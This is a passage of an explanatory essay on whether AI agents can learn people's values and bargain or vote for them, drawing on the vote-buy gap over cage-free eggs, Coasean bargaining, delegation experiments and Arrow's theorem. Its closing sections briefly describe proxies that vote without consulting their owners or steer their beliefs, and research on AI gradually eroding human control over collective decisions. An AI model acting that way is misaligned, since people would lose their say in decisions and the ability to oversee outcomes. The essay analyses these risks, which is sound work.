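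So a difference between what people buy and what they support doesn't prove they have two sets of values. Sagoff's distinction is more about whether people have to give reasons. A student who likes skiing doesn't have to justify it to anyone. But if she says the country should protect its last wild valleys, someone can reply that California has plenty of wilderness, or that people from the cities deserve to see the mountains too. She may then have to defend her view or change it.

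### Choosing against your own interest

Sen reaches a similar conclusion by examining people's motives for their choices. He distinguishes sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, where you think the suffering is wrong and are ready to do something about it. Acting out of sympathy can still serve your own well-being, because you feel better when the other person does. Commitment can lead you to choose something you expect to leave you worse off than another option would. Peacock (2019) explains in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy* that this is why sympathy threatens standard economic theory less than commitment does.

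Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells his friend to choose, and the friend takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair. His friend asks which one he would have taken, and he says the small one. The friend replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. If the first boy had wanted the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure pleased him, he would have lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought it was the right thing to do. An agent that knew only his choices would conclude that he prefers small apples.

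The distinction also affects what an agent should do. Suppose a woman buys cage-free eggs because pictures of crowded cages upset her. If her own distress is all that matters to her, an agent could help just as much by hiding the pictures and buying cheaper eggs. If she thinks it is wrong to keep hens that way, hiding the pictures would defeat her purpose, since the hens would still be in the cages. An agent can't tell from her receipts which motive she has.

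Economists can define a preference as whatever a person chooses, so that commitments count as preferences too. Sen accepts that this theory can be tested, because people's choices might be inconsistent. But the theory then explains little, because it infers preferences from choices and uses those preferences to explain the same choices. The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his complaint about using one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, actual choices and idea of what should be done. Sen writes that anyone who saw no difference between these "must be a bit of a fool". An agent that works only from receipts makes the same mistake of treating what a person buys as what they value.

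### The eggs Californians bought and the law they passed

In November 2008, about 63% of California voters backed Proposition 2, which required the state's farmers to give hens enough room to turn around and spread their wings. At the time, 90% to 95% of the eggs Californians bought came from hens in small cages, according to the agricultural economist Lusk in *Why don't people vote like they shop*. Economists call this difference the vote-buy gap.

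Other figures show how few people bought cage-free eggs. Bovay and Sumner (2013) report that specialty eggs, a broader category, made up only 3.8% of the national market in January 2010. NC State (2022) gives a higher figure for California, 14% of consumption, from retail scanner data. In the supermarket data Bovay and Sumner cite, cage-free white eggs cost $1 a dozen more than ordinary ones, a premium of 56%.

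These are shares of eggs, not people, so they don't directly show how many voters bought caged eggs. But if voters shopped like everyone else and 10% of people bought all the cage-free eggs, then at least 53 of every 100 voters supported the law and bought caged eggs. People who don't buy eggs are too few to explain this, since 94% of American households buy them, according to WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs* (2019).

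The voters might still have cared more about animals than the average shopper did. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* by having the same people shop and vote. Participants first chose between real snacks, some made with eggs from caged hens, and then voted on whether to ban the snacks made with those eggs. Some people voted to ban the kind of snack they had just chosen. The gap between voting and buying can therefore exist within one person, and an agent that had watched that person shop would have expected the opposite vote.

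### Why people vote one way and shop another

Lena's mistake about the label is one possible explanation. Some shoppers may vote for cage-free eggs believing that they already buy them. Paul and colleagues found some support for this, and for a "bandwagon" explanation, in which people vote for what they think others support. But the evidence is thin, since *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, a thesis about the same experiment, reports no strong support for any explanation. Voters can also be badly informed about prices, and someone who doesn't know that cage-free eggs cost $1 more may vote for a law they would regret when they shop.

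Omar's reason was that he didn't want to pay alone. Californians each eat about 300 eggs a year, according to NC State, which is roughly what one hen lays. If cage-free eggs cost $1 more per dozen, buying them would cost him an extra $25 a year and get about one hen out of a cage. If a law made everyone buy them, he would still pay the extra $25, but about 40 million hens would benefit. A person can easily think $25 is too much to pay to help one hen but worth paying to help 40 million. By the same reasoning, a household can buy the dirty heater and vote to ban it.

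For example, the shopper whose *v* was 32 cents doesn't buy the cage-free eggs, since *v* adds up to $8 a year over 25 cartons. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole $8 reflects concern for one hen, and that she cares a millionth as much about each of the other hens. Freeing 40 million of them would still be worth $320 a year to her, so she would vote for the law.

If one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of settling a statewide election, voting yes also adds only 0.0025 cents to a person's expected egg bill. This doesn't in itself favour either side, because the vote's expected benefit to hens shrinks in the same proportion. But it gives people little reason to find out what the law would cost, and lets them feel generous for almost nothing. Proposition 2 made it even easier to feel generous at little cost, because it regulated Californian farms but didn't stop shops from selling cheap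 eggs from other states. A later state law closed that gap.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the low cost of a vote isn't the whole explanation. In 2018, Californians also approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, by a similar margin. Paul and colleagues still found a gap in a small experiment, where one vote is more likely to matter than in a state election.

The remaining explanation is Sagoff's, that people apply different values when they shop and when they vote. It is the hardest to test, since someone who votes out of principle and someone who merely doesn't want to pay alone may behave the same way. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations* describes a survey that comes closer than most to testing it. Researchers told residents of California, Massachusetts and Nevada that their state required cage-free eggs, and asked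 how much they would need to save to vote to repeal the requirement. The researchers allowed for people who would refuse however large the saving. Such a refusal looks more like a moral judgement than a taste in eggs, although the saving was imaginary, so people gave up no real money by refusing it.

These explanations can all be partly true, and different ones may apply to different voters. Lusk (2018) surveyed more than 2,000 American egg consumers in *Consumer Beliefs, Knowledge, and Willingness-to-Pay for Sustainability-Related Poultry Production Practices* and found that the amount they would pay for cage-free eggs varied widely. An agent therefore can't assume that its principal shares the typical shopper's motives, even if economists eventually agree on what those are.

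### Putting a price on a judgement

Many economists see no need for a separate category of citizen judgements. The economist Kopp, in *Environmental economics not dead but thriving*, replies to Sagoff that people also have preferences, including ethical ones, about the state of society. On this view, Sagoff's students preferred a country in which Mineral King stayed wild. Economists could measure that preference by asking what the students would pay to keep it wild, and add the answers to the resort's other costs and benefits.

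In *Environmental economics an epitaph*, Sagoff doubts that satisfying preferences in this sense contributes much to people's welfare, and objects that economists put hypothetical choices in place of actual ones. Treating a judgement as a sum of money is also a problem. A jury doesn't reach its verdict by asking what each juror would pay for an acquittal, because the amount has nothing to do with whether the defendant is guilty. Deciding that way would also give rich jurors more influence than poor ones.

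But unlike a jury, a community has to decide how much to spend. It may agree that wetlands deserve protection and still have to choose between buying another marsh and hiring more nurses. Agreeing that both are important doesn't settle that choice, and asking people about money at least makes them think about what they would give up.

People may not be able to answer such questions sensibly. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, tested surveys that ask people what they would pay for something nobody sells. They told shoppers at two malls near Atlanta that migrating ducks and geese were dying in ponds of waste oil far away, and asked what the shoppers would pay to cover the ponds. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Between 281 and 288 people in each group gave usable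 answers.

| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

Increasing the number of birds a hundredfold raised the average offer by only 10%, and most of the statistical tests found no significant difference between the groups. People who hunted waterfowl generally offered more than others, so the answers weren't random. But people seem to have been expressing support for the cause, without working out what each bird was worth to them.

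Exxon paid for the research when it faced claims for damage to nature, after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. It stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable, although one of the researchers later wrote that the company hadn't influenced the choice of topics or methods. The economist Michael Hanemann objected that the questionnaires also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so people who paid attention to the percentages may have seen little difference. The result was still influential. In 1993, a panel of experts advising the American government on these surveys wanted them to show that people's answers change with the amount of damage.

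The result also weakens the simple account of why Omar votes for the law, which assumes that 40 million hens matter to him far more than one does. If the egg shopper's concern grew as slowly as the offers for birds did, by 10% for every hundredfold increase, her $8 for one hen would grow to only about $11.50 for 40 million, and she would vote against a law that cost her $25. This extrapolates far beyond anything the researchers tested, but it shows how much the account depends on whether people respond to the number of hens at all.

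The form of the question can matter even more. In another experiment, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to reduce the damage from oil spills. Only 3% offered $1,000 or more when asked to name an amount, but 34% said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000. An agent that asked its principal about wilderness or hens could also get very different answers depending on the form of the question, and then spend real money based on them.

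### Things that money measures badly

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They use a tool, love a child, respect a colleague and admire a landscape. Market rules let buyers take what they want without explaining why, which suits things that people simply use but suits other things badly. For example, someone who sends a friend $50 for visiting them in hospital has misunderstood the visit, even if the price is fair. Anderson thinks that goods such as a national park need a public discussion in which people can work out how to value them together.

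If she is right, an agent can't learn what a forest means to someone by estimating *v* more accurately, because *v* can only be an amount of money. But a price doesn't always change how people value something. Couples buy wedding rings, for example, and don't usually think of them as interchangeable with anything else that costs $600.

The philosopher Debra Satz is less convinced that a good's meaning settles whether people should trade it. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she looks instead at the people involved and the consequences. She calls a market "noxious" if it exploits desperate people, relies on people who don't understand what they are agreeing to or have someone else deciding for them, or does extreme harm to individuals or society. Child labour is one of her examples, because parents make a bargain that harms their child.

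A man in debt might tell his agent to sell one of his kidneys for the best price it can get. The agent may understand his wishes perfectly. Satz worries that the man has no good alternative, and that a legal market could make things worse for other poor people, for instance if lenders began to treat a kidney as security for a loan. His wishes matter, but a community also has reasons to decide whether such a market should exist, and no agent could learn those reasons from his purchases or instructions.

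### Telling the agent instead

People could avoid much of this guesswork by telling their agents what they value. Omar could say, "I care about hens, so buy cage-free eggs if they cost at most $1 more." If Lena said the same, her agent would stop relying on the words "farm fresh". For ordinary purchases, this is a good way to deal with misleading receipts. It also lets people improve on their habits, since an agent that learned only from past purchases would keep repeating choices they regret.

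A person's stated values may not tell the agent how to trade them off. Suppose Omar also tells the agent to keep his carbon emissions low. Cage-free hens generally need more feed per egg, so the eggs that are better for the hens may be worse for the climate. Omar may never have thought about how to balance the two, and if the agent chooses without telling him, it has made an ethical decision on his behalf. The agent could show him what a rule of buying cage-free eggs would mean, such as spending $25 more a year and causing slightly higher emissions, and ask again after a month whether he still agrees with it. His answer would then depend less on how one question was worded.

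Omar also wants assurance that other people will do their part. He could tell his agent to buy cage-free eggs once half the state does. But if only 10% of people buy them now and everyone else gives the same instruction, all the agents will wait, even though they would all buy cage-free eggs if half the state already did. A law can solve this by binding everyone from the same date, and so can a credible agreement among enough shoppers. Even exact information about Omar's values doesn't help his agent without information about what other people will do.

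A law would also bind people who don't share his view. In *Why don't we vote like we shop*, Lusk credits the economist Glynn Tonsor with calling Proposition 2 an unfunded mandate. Voters made farmers adopt costlier methods that shoppers had been unwilling to pay for. A family of four might also have to spend another $100 a year on eggs, which is a serious expense for some households. Omar owes these people a reason they could consider, and his agent's knowledge that he cares about hens doesn't provide one.

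According to the philosopher Russell Keat, such conflicts are between values that people share, and they have to resolve them as citizens. The farmer may dislike cages as much as Omar does, and Omar may not want to bankrupt anyone. If Omar learned at a public hearing that the farmer needs another six years to pay for new cages, he could support a later starting date without caring any less about the hens. An agent still following his instructions from last month would ask for the law to start in January.

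## Could agents settle shared problems by bargaining or voting for people?

Omar might not need a law if he and the other Californians who care about hens paid farmers to open the cages. Nobody organises this today because it would cost too much to find millions of willing people, agree what each should pay and collect the money. Personal agents could do most of that work cheaply.

### Paying for cleaner air

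In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the outcome worth most to them as a group, no matter who held the legal right at the start.

Suppose that each year a wood stove saves its owner $100 and does $300 of damage to the one neighbour who breathes its smoke. If the owner has a right to burn wood, the neighbour can pay her $200 to stop, which leaves each of them $100 better off. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the owner would have to offer at least $300 for permission, and the stove isn't worth that to her. The smoke stops in both cases, and the law affects only whether the neighbour has to pay to stop it.

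Coase knew that real bargaining usually involves transaction costs. Agents could greatly reduce these costs because they are limited by computing power rather than a person's time. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to start negotiations months early, run many at once and continue long after a person would have given up.

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, builds a system on this idea in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines a delivery truck approaching a street where a child with asthma lives. The residents' agents broadcast a price for driving a diesel truck past their homes, and the truck's agent either pays this "clean air fee" or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, the agents drop the price to nothing, whereas a ban on diesel would treat both trips alike.

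Krier also expects agents to help people who are now too scattered to organise. Ten thousand residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's extra pollution. An escrow service, which holds the money until both sides have done their part, could enforce small deals automatically. Krier still wants courts to back up the agents, and the state to forbid dangers such as man-made pandemics outright. Obadia (2026), a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, shares much of this vision and expects agents to negotiate and verify agreements for people at little cost.

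If all this worked, a town could leave many more matters to its residents, who could settle them without a majority overruling anyone. The price of each nuisance would reflect how much it bothered the people who live with it.

### Why free bargaining can still fail

The two neighbours reached a deal easily because each knew what the stove was worth to the other. Real neighbours have to guess, and each gains by misleading the other. The owner will exaggerate how much she loves her stove, and the neighbour will play down the smoke.

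The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite worked out in 1983 how much is lost this way. Let *v* be what clean air is worth to the neighbour (the buyer) and *c* what the owner (the seller) loses by giving up her stove. Suppose each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each person knows only their own. A deal is worthwhile whenever *v* is greater than *c*. If they made every worthwhile deal, the average gain would be 1/6.

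In one simple scheme, the neighbour and the owner each submit a sealed price. If the neighbour's offer is at least as high as the owner's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. When both bluff as well as they can, one stable result is that the neighbour offers ⅔*v* + 1/12 and the owner asks for ⅔*c* + 1/4. They then trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

Suppose 1 stands for $1,000, the smoke costs the neighbour $600, and the stove is worth $450 to its owner. The neighbour offers about $483 and the owner asks for $550, so they make no deal and the stove keeps burning. A deal would have made them $150 better off in total.

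The average gain under this scheme is 9/64, the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from *d* = 1/4 to 1, where *d* = *v* − *c*. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other scheme can achieve a higher average gain if both people may refuse, neither will act against their own interest, and nobody else puts in money. In dollars, the pair gain an average of about $141 out of a possible $167. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but only ones where the gain would have been small.

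Faster agents can't change this result, because the deals fail from bluffing rather than lack of time. A loyal agent will bluff for its principal just as the principal would, and probably better. But two neighbours who get 84% of the possible gain do well compared with neighbours who never bargain, so the theorem is a weak reason to give up on bargaining between two people.

### Holdouts and free riders

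Agreement is harder to reach in larger groups. Krier imagines a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and must find a price that every homeowner nearby would accept. If there are 100 owners and each is 98% likely to accept a given offer, the chance that they all accept is about 13%. An owner who knows that the developer needs everyone's consent can also hold out for far more than the view is worth to her.

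Developers have sometimes avoided holdouts by concealing their identity. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers wouldn't find out who was buying and raise their prices. Agents could make this secrecy easy, but it works by keeping sellers ignorant of what their land is worth to the buyer.

Krier prefers a "bargaining club". Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these numbers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer that pays every owner the same amount. He argues that owners will then be honest, because exaggerating might make the deal fail and wouldn't increase their own payment.

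The owner with the highest number, though, can gain by exaggerating it. Suppose 99 owners would accept $5,000 and one widow would accept $8,000. If everyone must agree to the same payment, it has to be at least $8,000. If she claims $10,000, she raises the payment for everyone, including herself, and the developer may well still pay. The club could ignore her and settle for $5,000 each, but then she would lose her view for less than it is worth to her. Imposing that settlement on her would be a collective choice, even if the club called it a bargain.

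He also suggests charging people a regular fee based on the price they claim, so that an absurd claim soon becomes expensive. This would deter bluffing, but it would also charge more to a family that honestly claims a high price because they are attached to the street where they grew up.

Free riders pose the opposite problem, because they stay out of a deal and still enjoy its benefits. In the town of 1,000 households, a dirty heater saves its owner $100 but costs every household 30 cents, so if they all buy one, each ends up $200 worse off. Their agents could draw up a contract in an evening, under which everyone who signs buys a clean heater once enough others have signed.

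| Number who sign | Result for each signer | Result for each household that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | (no signers) | −$200 |
| 334 | −$199.80 | −$99.80 |
| 600 | −$120 | −$20 |
| 900 | −$30 | +$70 |
| 1,000 | $0 | (none left) |

Once 334 households have signed, the signers are better off than they would be without a contract. But those who stay out are always $100 better off than the signers, so a loyal agent will advise its principal to wait and let others sign.

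The contract could require all 1,000 signatures, which would prevent free riding. But then any household could refuse to sign unless the others paid it. The deal is worth $200 to each of the others, so if one household demands $10,000, they are better off paying about $10 each than losing the deal. The next household can make the same demand. A law avoids both problems because nobody can refuse to join, though it can also bind people it makes worse off.

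### Proof and promises

Agents in a negotiation could prove facts to each other and make promises that their principals can't break, both of which people find difficult.

Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides could commit their agents in advance to ask every lawful question and pass on only the relevant answers. A job applicant could then find out about maternity leave without the employer learning that she wanted to know. In a bargain over smoke, an owner whose stove saves her $950 would want her agent to prove it from her heating bills. The neighbour would then suspect that owners who prove nothing save less, so an owner who saves $900 would want to prove it too. The same reasoning applies to owners with smaller savings, until the neighbour suspects that anyone who proves nothing saves almost nothing. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result depends on private information, so it no longer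 applies once everyone has proved what they know.

This works for heating bills, but she can't document how much she enjoys sitting by a fire. Her agent could show the other side its record of her preferences, but if she expects that, she can exaggerate to her agent from the start, and it will report the exaggeration as her real preference. Proof can also be intrusive, since the neighbour may not want the whole street to know about his child's asthma. Krier hopes that cryptography will let agents prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. That would protect the family's privacy but wouldn't stop people from exaggerating their preferences.

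Binding promises would help Omar, whose agent might otherwise wait for other shoppers' agents while they waited for it. If each agent could promise to switch to cage-free eggs as soon as enough others had promised, a computer could count the promises and start everyone on the same day. This solves the problem for people who want to do their share, but it doesn't stop others from letting Omar pay.

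Promises can also block a deal. An owner might bind her agent to accept nothing below $900, hoping the neighbour will give in. If he has bound his own agent to offer no more than $600, they can't agree, even if he would have paid $950.

### What happens when people commit through agents

Tom Lenaerts, a computer scientist in Brussels, and his colleagues have tested whether committing through an agent helps people reach a shared goal. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reached 120, everyone kept what they had left; otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it. The game represents problems like climate change, where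 people have to give something up now to avoid a disaster later.

The fair share is 20 units each. If everyone contributes that much, each player keeps 20 units, but if no one contributes, each keeps only 4 on average. Each player would still rather the others filled the pot.

Some participants picked one of five ready-made agents at the start and then watched it play. One always gave nothing, two gave a fixed amount, and two reacted to what the others had given in the previous round. The experimenters labelled the agents only with letters, so that none sounded kinder than another. Other participants set the rules for their own agent. None of them could change their agent during the game.

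| Who played | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six ready-made agents | 15 | 86.7% |
| Six agents that participants set up | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

People tended to choose agents that helped the group, and few chose the one that gave nothing. In some experiments with human delegates, people instead picked whoever would give away the least and let the delegate take the blame. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the agents worked as a commitment, because a player who has already chosen an agent can't stop giving halfway through out of temptation or anger at someone who gives less.

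However, the numbers are small. Across both kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still appear by chance about one time in six. The results for people also came from an earlier experiment. According to a preprint of the study, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), the participants were mostly students, and the pandemic prevented further sessions.

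The larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. Its 460 participants, recruited online, played in groups of four with a target of 80 units. A group that missed the target had only a 50% risk of losing everything, so a group that gave nothing would keep as much on average as one that contributed its fair share. Some people played for themselves, while others programmed an agent with a first move, two strategies and a point at which to switch between them. Each group then played an unexpected second game.

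When players could give only 0, 2 or 4 units, delegating groups gave more than groups that played for themselves, but succeeded about equally often. The delegating groups put in an average of 92 units, 12 more than they needed to. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of the delegating groups. The delegating groups didn't give significantly less in this version, and their average was exactly the required 80 units. Many still fell short because their agents could only follow the rules they had, while people who played for themselves could see that the pot was running short and add a little.

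In both experiments, delegating groups also shared the cost less equally, with some members giving much more than others and ending with less. This inequality may matter less to people who delegate, since those whose group failed in the first game gave more in the second. Groups that played for themselves and failed in the first game tended to give less in the second, but there were only seven of them, too few to conclude much about resentment.

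The evidence so far suggests that an agent's fixed promise helps when people would otherwise back out, and does harm when the group needs to adjust along the way. By contrast, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better* (2024), which presents an earlier theoretical model by some of the same researchers, found that committing to the wrong agent is better than acting directly and making one's own mistakes. That result depends on how many mistakes people make, and in the follow-up they made surprisingly few.

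In the 2022 experiment, most people who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time, even though delegating groups had done better. Those who had set up their own agent were more willing to delegate again. People also distrusted agents. In mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought people had given more than the agents, although the agents had given very slightly more. If a town's residents blame each other's agents for every shortfall, they may find it hard to keep an agreement going, even if the agents behave well.

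All these agents followed simple rules, so we can learn only a little from them about today's agents, which run on language models. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which puts language models into the same game, cites earlier work in which groups of them overused a shared resource and reasoning models left others to contribute. In another study it cites, models could keep giving the same amount to a common fund that returned nothing, which suggests habit more than judgement. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes a new series of experiments, designed for 3,200 people, that compares rule-based agents with language models. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that existing models usually treat agents as independent, although agents from the same company might coordinate.

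Lenaerts told his university, VUB, that delegating works only if people keep thinking about how they set up their agents.

### People with little to offer

Even perfect bargaining gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose the neighbour who breathes the smoke is poor. She can pay at most $60 a year for clean air, but if she had a right to it, she wouldn't sell that right for less than $500. The stove saves its owner $100. If the owner has the right to burn wood, the smoke continues, and if the neighbour has the right to clean air, it stops. Coase's conclusion that the outcome is the same either way no longer holds.

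Krier accepts this. His example is a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now, and he notes that people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. He suggests that governments could provide basic agents for people who can't afford one, much as they provide public defenders. Such an agent would help the neighbour find the best deal, but she would still have only $60 to spend. Krier concludes that a community has to choose the starting rights through its democratic institutions. Bargaining between agents therefore can't entirely replace collective choice, because people have to decide together who owns what before they can trade.

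People who don't exist yet have nothing to offer in a bargain. Suppose a factory can save $200 today by burying waste that will do $1,000 of damage in 100 years. Everyone alive might agree to this, since the people it will harm can't object. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from a book about AI and democracy, suggests giving future generations, children and animals their own AI representatives.

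Such an agent has no principal to ask, so someone alive has to decide what it should want and how much it may spend. If they discount future money by 3% a year, $1,000 of damage in a century counts as $52 today, which isn't enough for the agent to stop the factory. At 1% a year, the same damage counts as $370, which is enough. However well the agent negotiates, the outcome depends on the discount rate people chose for it.

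### An agent that knows how you would vote

Krier would give every person's agent an equal vote on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, because he doesn't want money to settle everything. An AI system that votes or negotiates on public matters for a person is called a political proxy.

AI Frontiers explains how an AI voting proxy might work. The proxy would learn from its owner's past votes and their conversations. It would need to ask the owner about a new ballot question only if it were unsure. It could also make a guess and check it with the owner, so that both would learn how far to trust it. Owners could decide how often it consulted them. Ballots could then contain hundreds of questions, and in the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote on laws, like a legislature.

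People with less money and less free time vote less often, so a free AI proxy could get their views counted. That would make representation more equal, but it wouldn't by itself keep people in charge of what their proxies do.

The value of having agents bargain or vote for people depends on how well a model can predict one particular person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues conducted two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and built a model of each one. The models predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Because people's answers changed even over two weeks, a perfect record of someone's views would soon be slightly out of date.

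Later work found weaker results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Further Opportunities* (2025), Peng and colleagues compared people with models of them across 19 studies and 164 measures. The correlation between a person's answers and their model's was only about 0.2 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. Detailed personal data helped the models capture how people differed, but hardly improved predictions of a particular person's exact answer. The models were more accurate for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate. These were surveys and experiments, not elections, and today's models may do better. But a proxy with the same weakness would be least accurate for some of the people it was supposed to bring in.

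Random mistakes rarely change the result of a large vote. Suppose 55% of a town supports a rule and each AI proxy has a 10% chance of misreading its owner's view. About 54% of the proxies then vote for the rule, and it still passes. If they instead misread 20% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents, support falls to 48.5% and the rule fails. The proxies' overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, since they would still be right about 84.5% of the time. To find it, the town would have to compare error rates in a random sample of voters from each side.

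### When accurate votes go round in a circle

Suppose the proxies make no mistakes. The town is choosing between a ban on dirty heaters, a tax on them, and doing nothing. Three residents rank the options as follows.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has asthma | Ban | Tax | Nothing |
| Ben would rather pay than obey | Tax | Nothing | Ban |
| Cal is short of money, and thinks a tax would let the rich keep polluting | Nothing | Ban | Tax |

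Ana and Cal prefer a ban to a tax. Ana and Ben prefer a tax to doing nothing. But Ben and Cal prefer doing nothing to a ban. Whatever the town chooses, two of the three would rather have something else.

The order of voting then decides the result. If the town first compares the ban with the tax, the ban wins and then loses to doing nothing. If it first compares the tax with doing nothing, the tax wins and then loses to the ban. If it first compares doing nothing with the ban, doing nothing wins and then loses to the tax. Whoever sets the order can get any of the three results without changing anyone's vote.

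The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no voting rule completely removes this kind of problem. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all four of these modest conditions. The method must work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person may always get their way. Arrow assumed that everyone's ranking was known, so predicting rankings better doesn't help.

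AI Frontiers expresses the hope that better representation will lead to more stable policies. That may happen where most people agree, but in this town, daily votes by proxies could change the policy from no rule to a tax, then to a ban, and back to no rule within a week. Today's slow elections at least give people time to get used to a rule before someone overturns it.

The town could get out of the circle by counting how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options. But then each resident has a reason to exaggerate, as the owner of the stove did. If the town measures strength of feeling by what people would pay, it goes back to favouring the rich.

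It may be better to come up with another option. Generative social choice uses a language model to write proposals and predict who will support them. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish and colleagues asked a model to use opinions people had given in their own words to write statements that groups of them would strongly support, and to predict how much each person would agree with each statement. With 100 people and five statements, the method looks for a statement to represent each group of 20 or so with similar views, so a large minority gets its own. In a test on how chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of the 100 people felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) later extended the method's mathematical guarantees to cases where the model's work is only approximately right.

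For the heaters, a model might propose a ban that starts in six years, with grants for poor households. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each rank this just below their own favourite. It then beats the ban, the tax and doing nothing by two votes to one each time, so the vote no longer goes in a circle. This won't always work, because someone may draft another proposal that beats the compromise. The town would also still have to choose one of the five representative statements. The model's instructions determine which proposals residents see, so whoever writes those instructions has some of the power of the person who sets the order of voting.

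### Is a predicted vote a vote?

Suppose a woman dies the day before her town votes on a new library. Her proxy, drawing on ten years of experience with her, predicts with complete confidence that she would have supported it, and the prediction is probably right. Hardly anyone would count her vote, though, because an election both collects information about what people would prefer and gives each living citizen a chance to act, including by changing their mind on the way to the polling station.

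Similarly, a patient still has to consent even if his agent correctly predicts his choice. But that choice mostly affects his own body, whereas a vote helps impose a rule on other people. If someone votes to make others buy a different heater, they can reasonably expect him to have considered the rule, or at least to have chosen not to.

Many voters give their vote little thought. Some follow a party all their lives, and others copy a friend who reads the papers. A person who tells her proxy to support every school budget that raises her taxes by less than $50 has thought more about her vote than they have. She has decided how to vote, and the proxy only carries out her decision. If the proxy instead works out from her shopping and messages that she would probably support the budget, and votes for it without telling her, she has not taken part in the decision, even if she agrees with the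 result.

AI Frontiers warns that a proxy that votes for people may take away the learning, talking and arguing through which they form the political views it is supposed to represent. People might also come to believe whatever their proxy says they think. Several participants in Singapore accepted an agent's advice against their own first choice after reading its reasons, and a proxy could have the same effect on millions of voters. AI Frontiers suggests that people might limit AI to helping them deliberate and find agreement.

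A proxy also needs a detailed record of how its owner votes. The secret ballot protects people partly because they can't prove how they voted, so an employer who pays or threatens them can't be sure they voted as he wanted. With a proxy, he could ask to see the settings. It would be difficult to prevent owners from showing him, since they need to see the settings themselves to correct mistakes.

Requiring people to approve their ballots before a proxy casts them would bring a predicted vote much closer to a real one. The proxy could fill in the ballot and explain each choice in a sentence. This might work well for a dozen questions, but on the ballots with hundreds of questions that AI Frontiers imagines, most people would probably read the first few and approve the rest without reading them.

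## How could many sensible delegations weaken human control over collective decisions?

Most voters would have good reason to approve their AI proxies' answers to the last two hundred questions on a ballot without reading them, since studying every question would take days and one vote rarely changes a result. But if the whole town does this, the proxies will settle two hundred questions that hardly anyone has thought about. The town will have put the proxies in charge without anyone deciding to, just as Ithaca's travellers lost their railway through separate choices about how to make each trip.

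Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, thinks people could lose collective control through millions of decisions to delegate. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he says each decision might make perfect sense, and even feel like a relief, while together they leave no person in charge of the result.

### Counting who can win a vote

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, analyse group decisions through decisive coalitions, like the 501 households with enough votes to make the whole town pay for their road. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. The paper proposes three measures: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. It also identifies three ways AI can reduce people's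 influence: people can drop out of a decision, AI systems can join the group that makes it, or AI can shape which options people consider.

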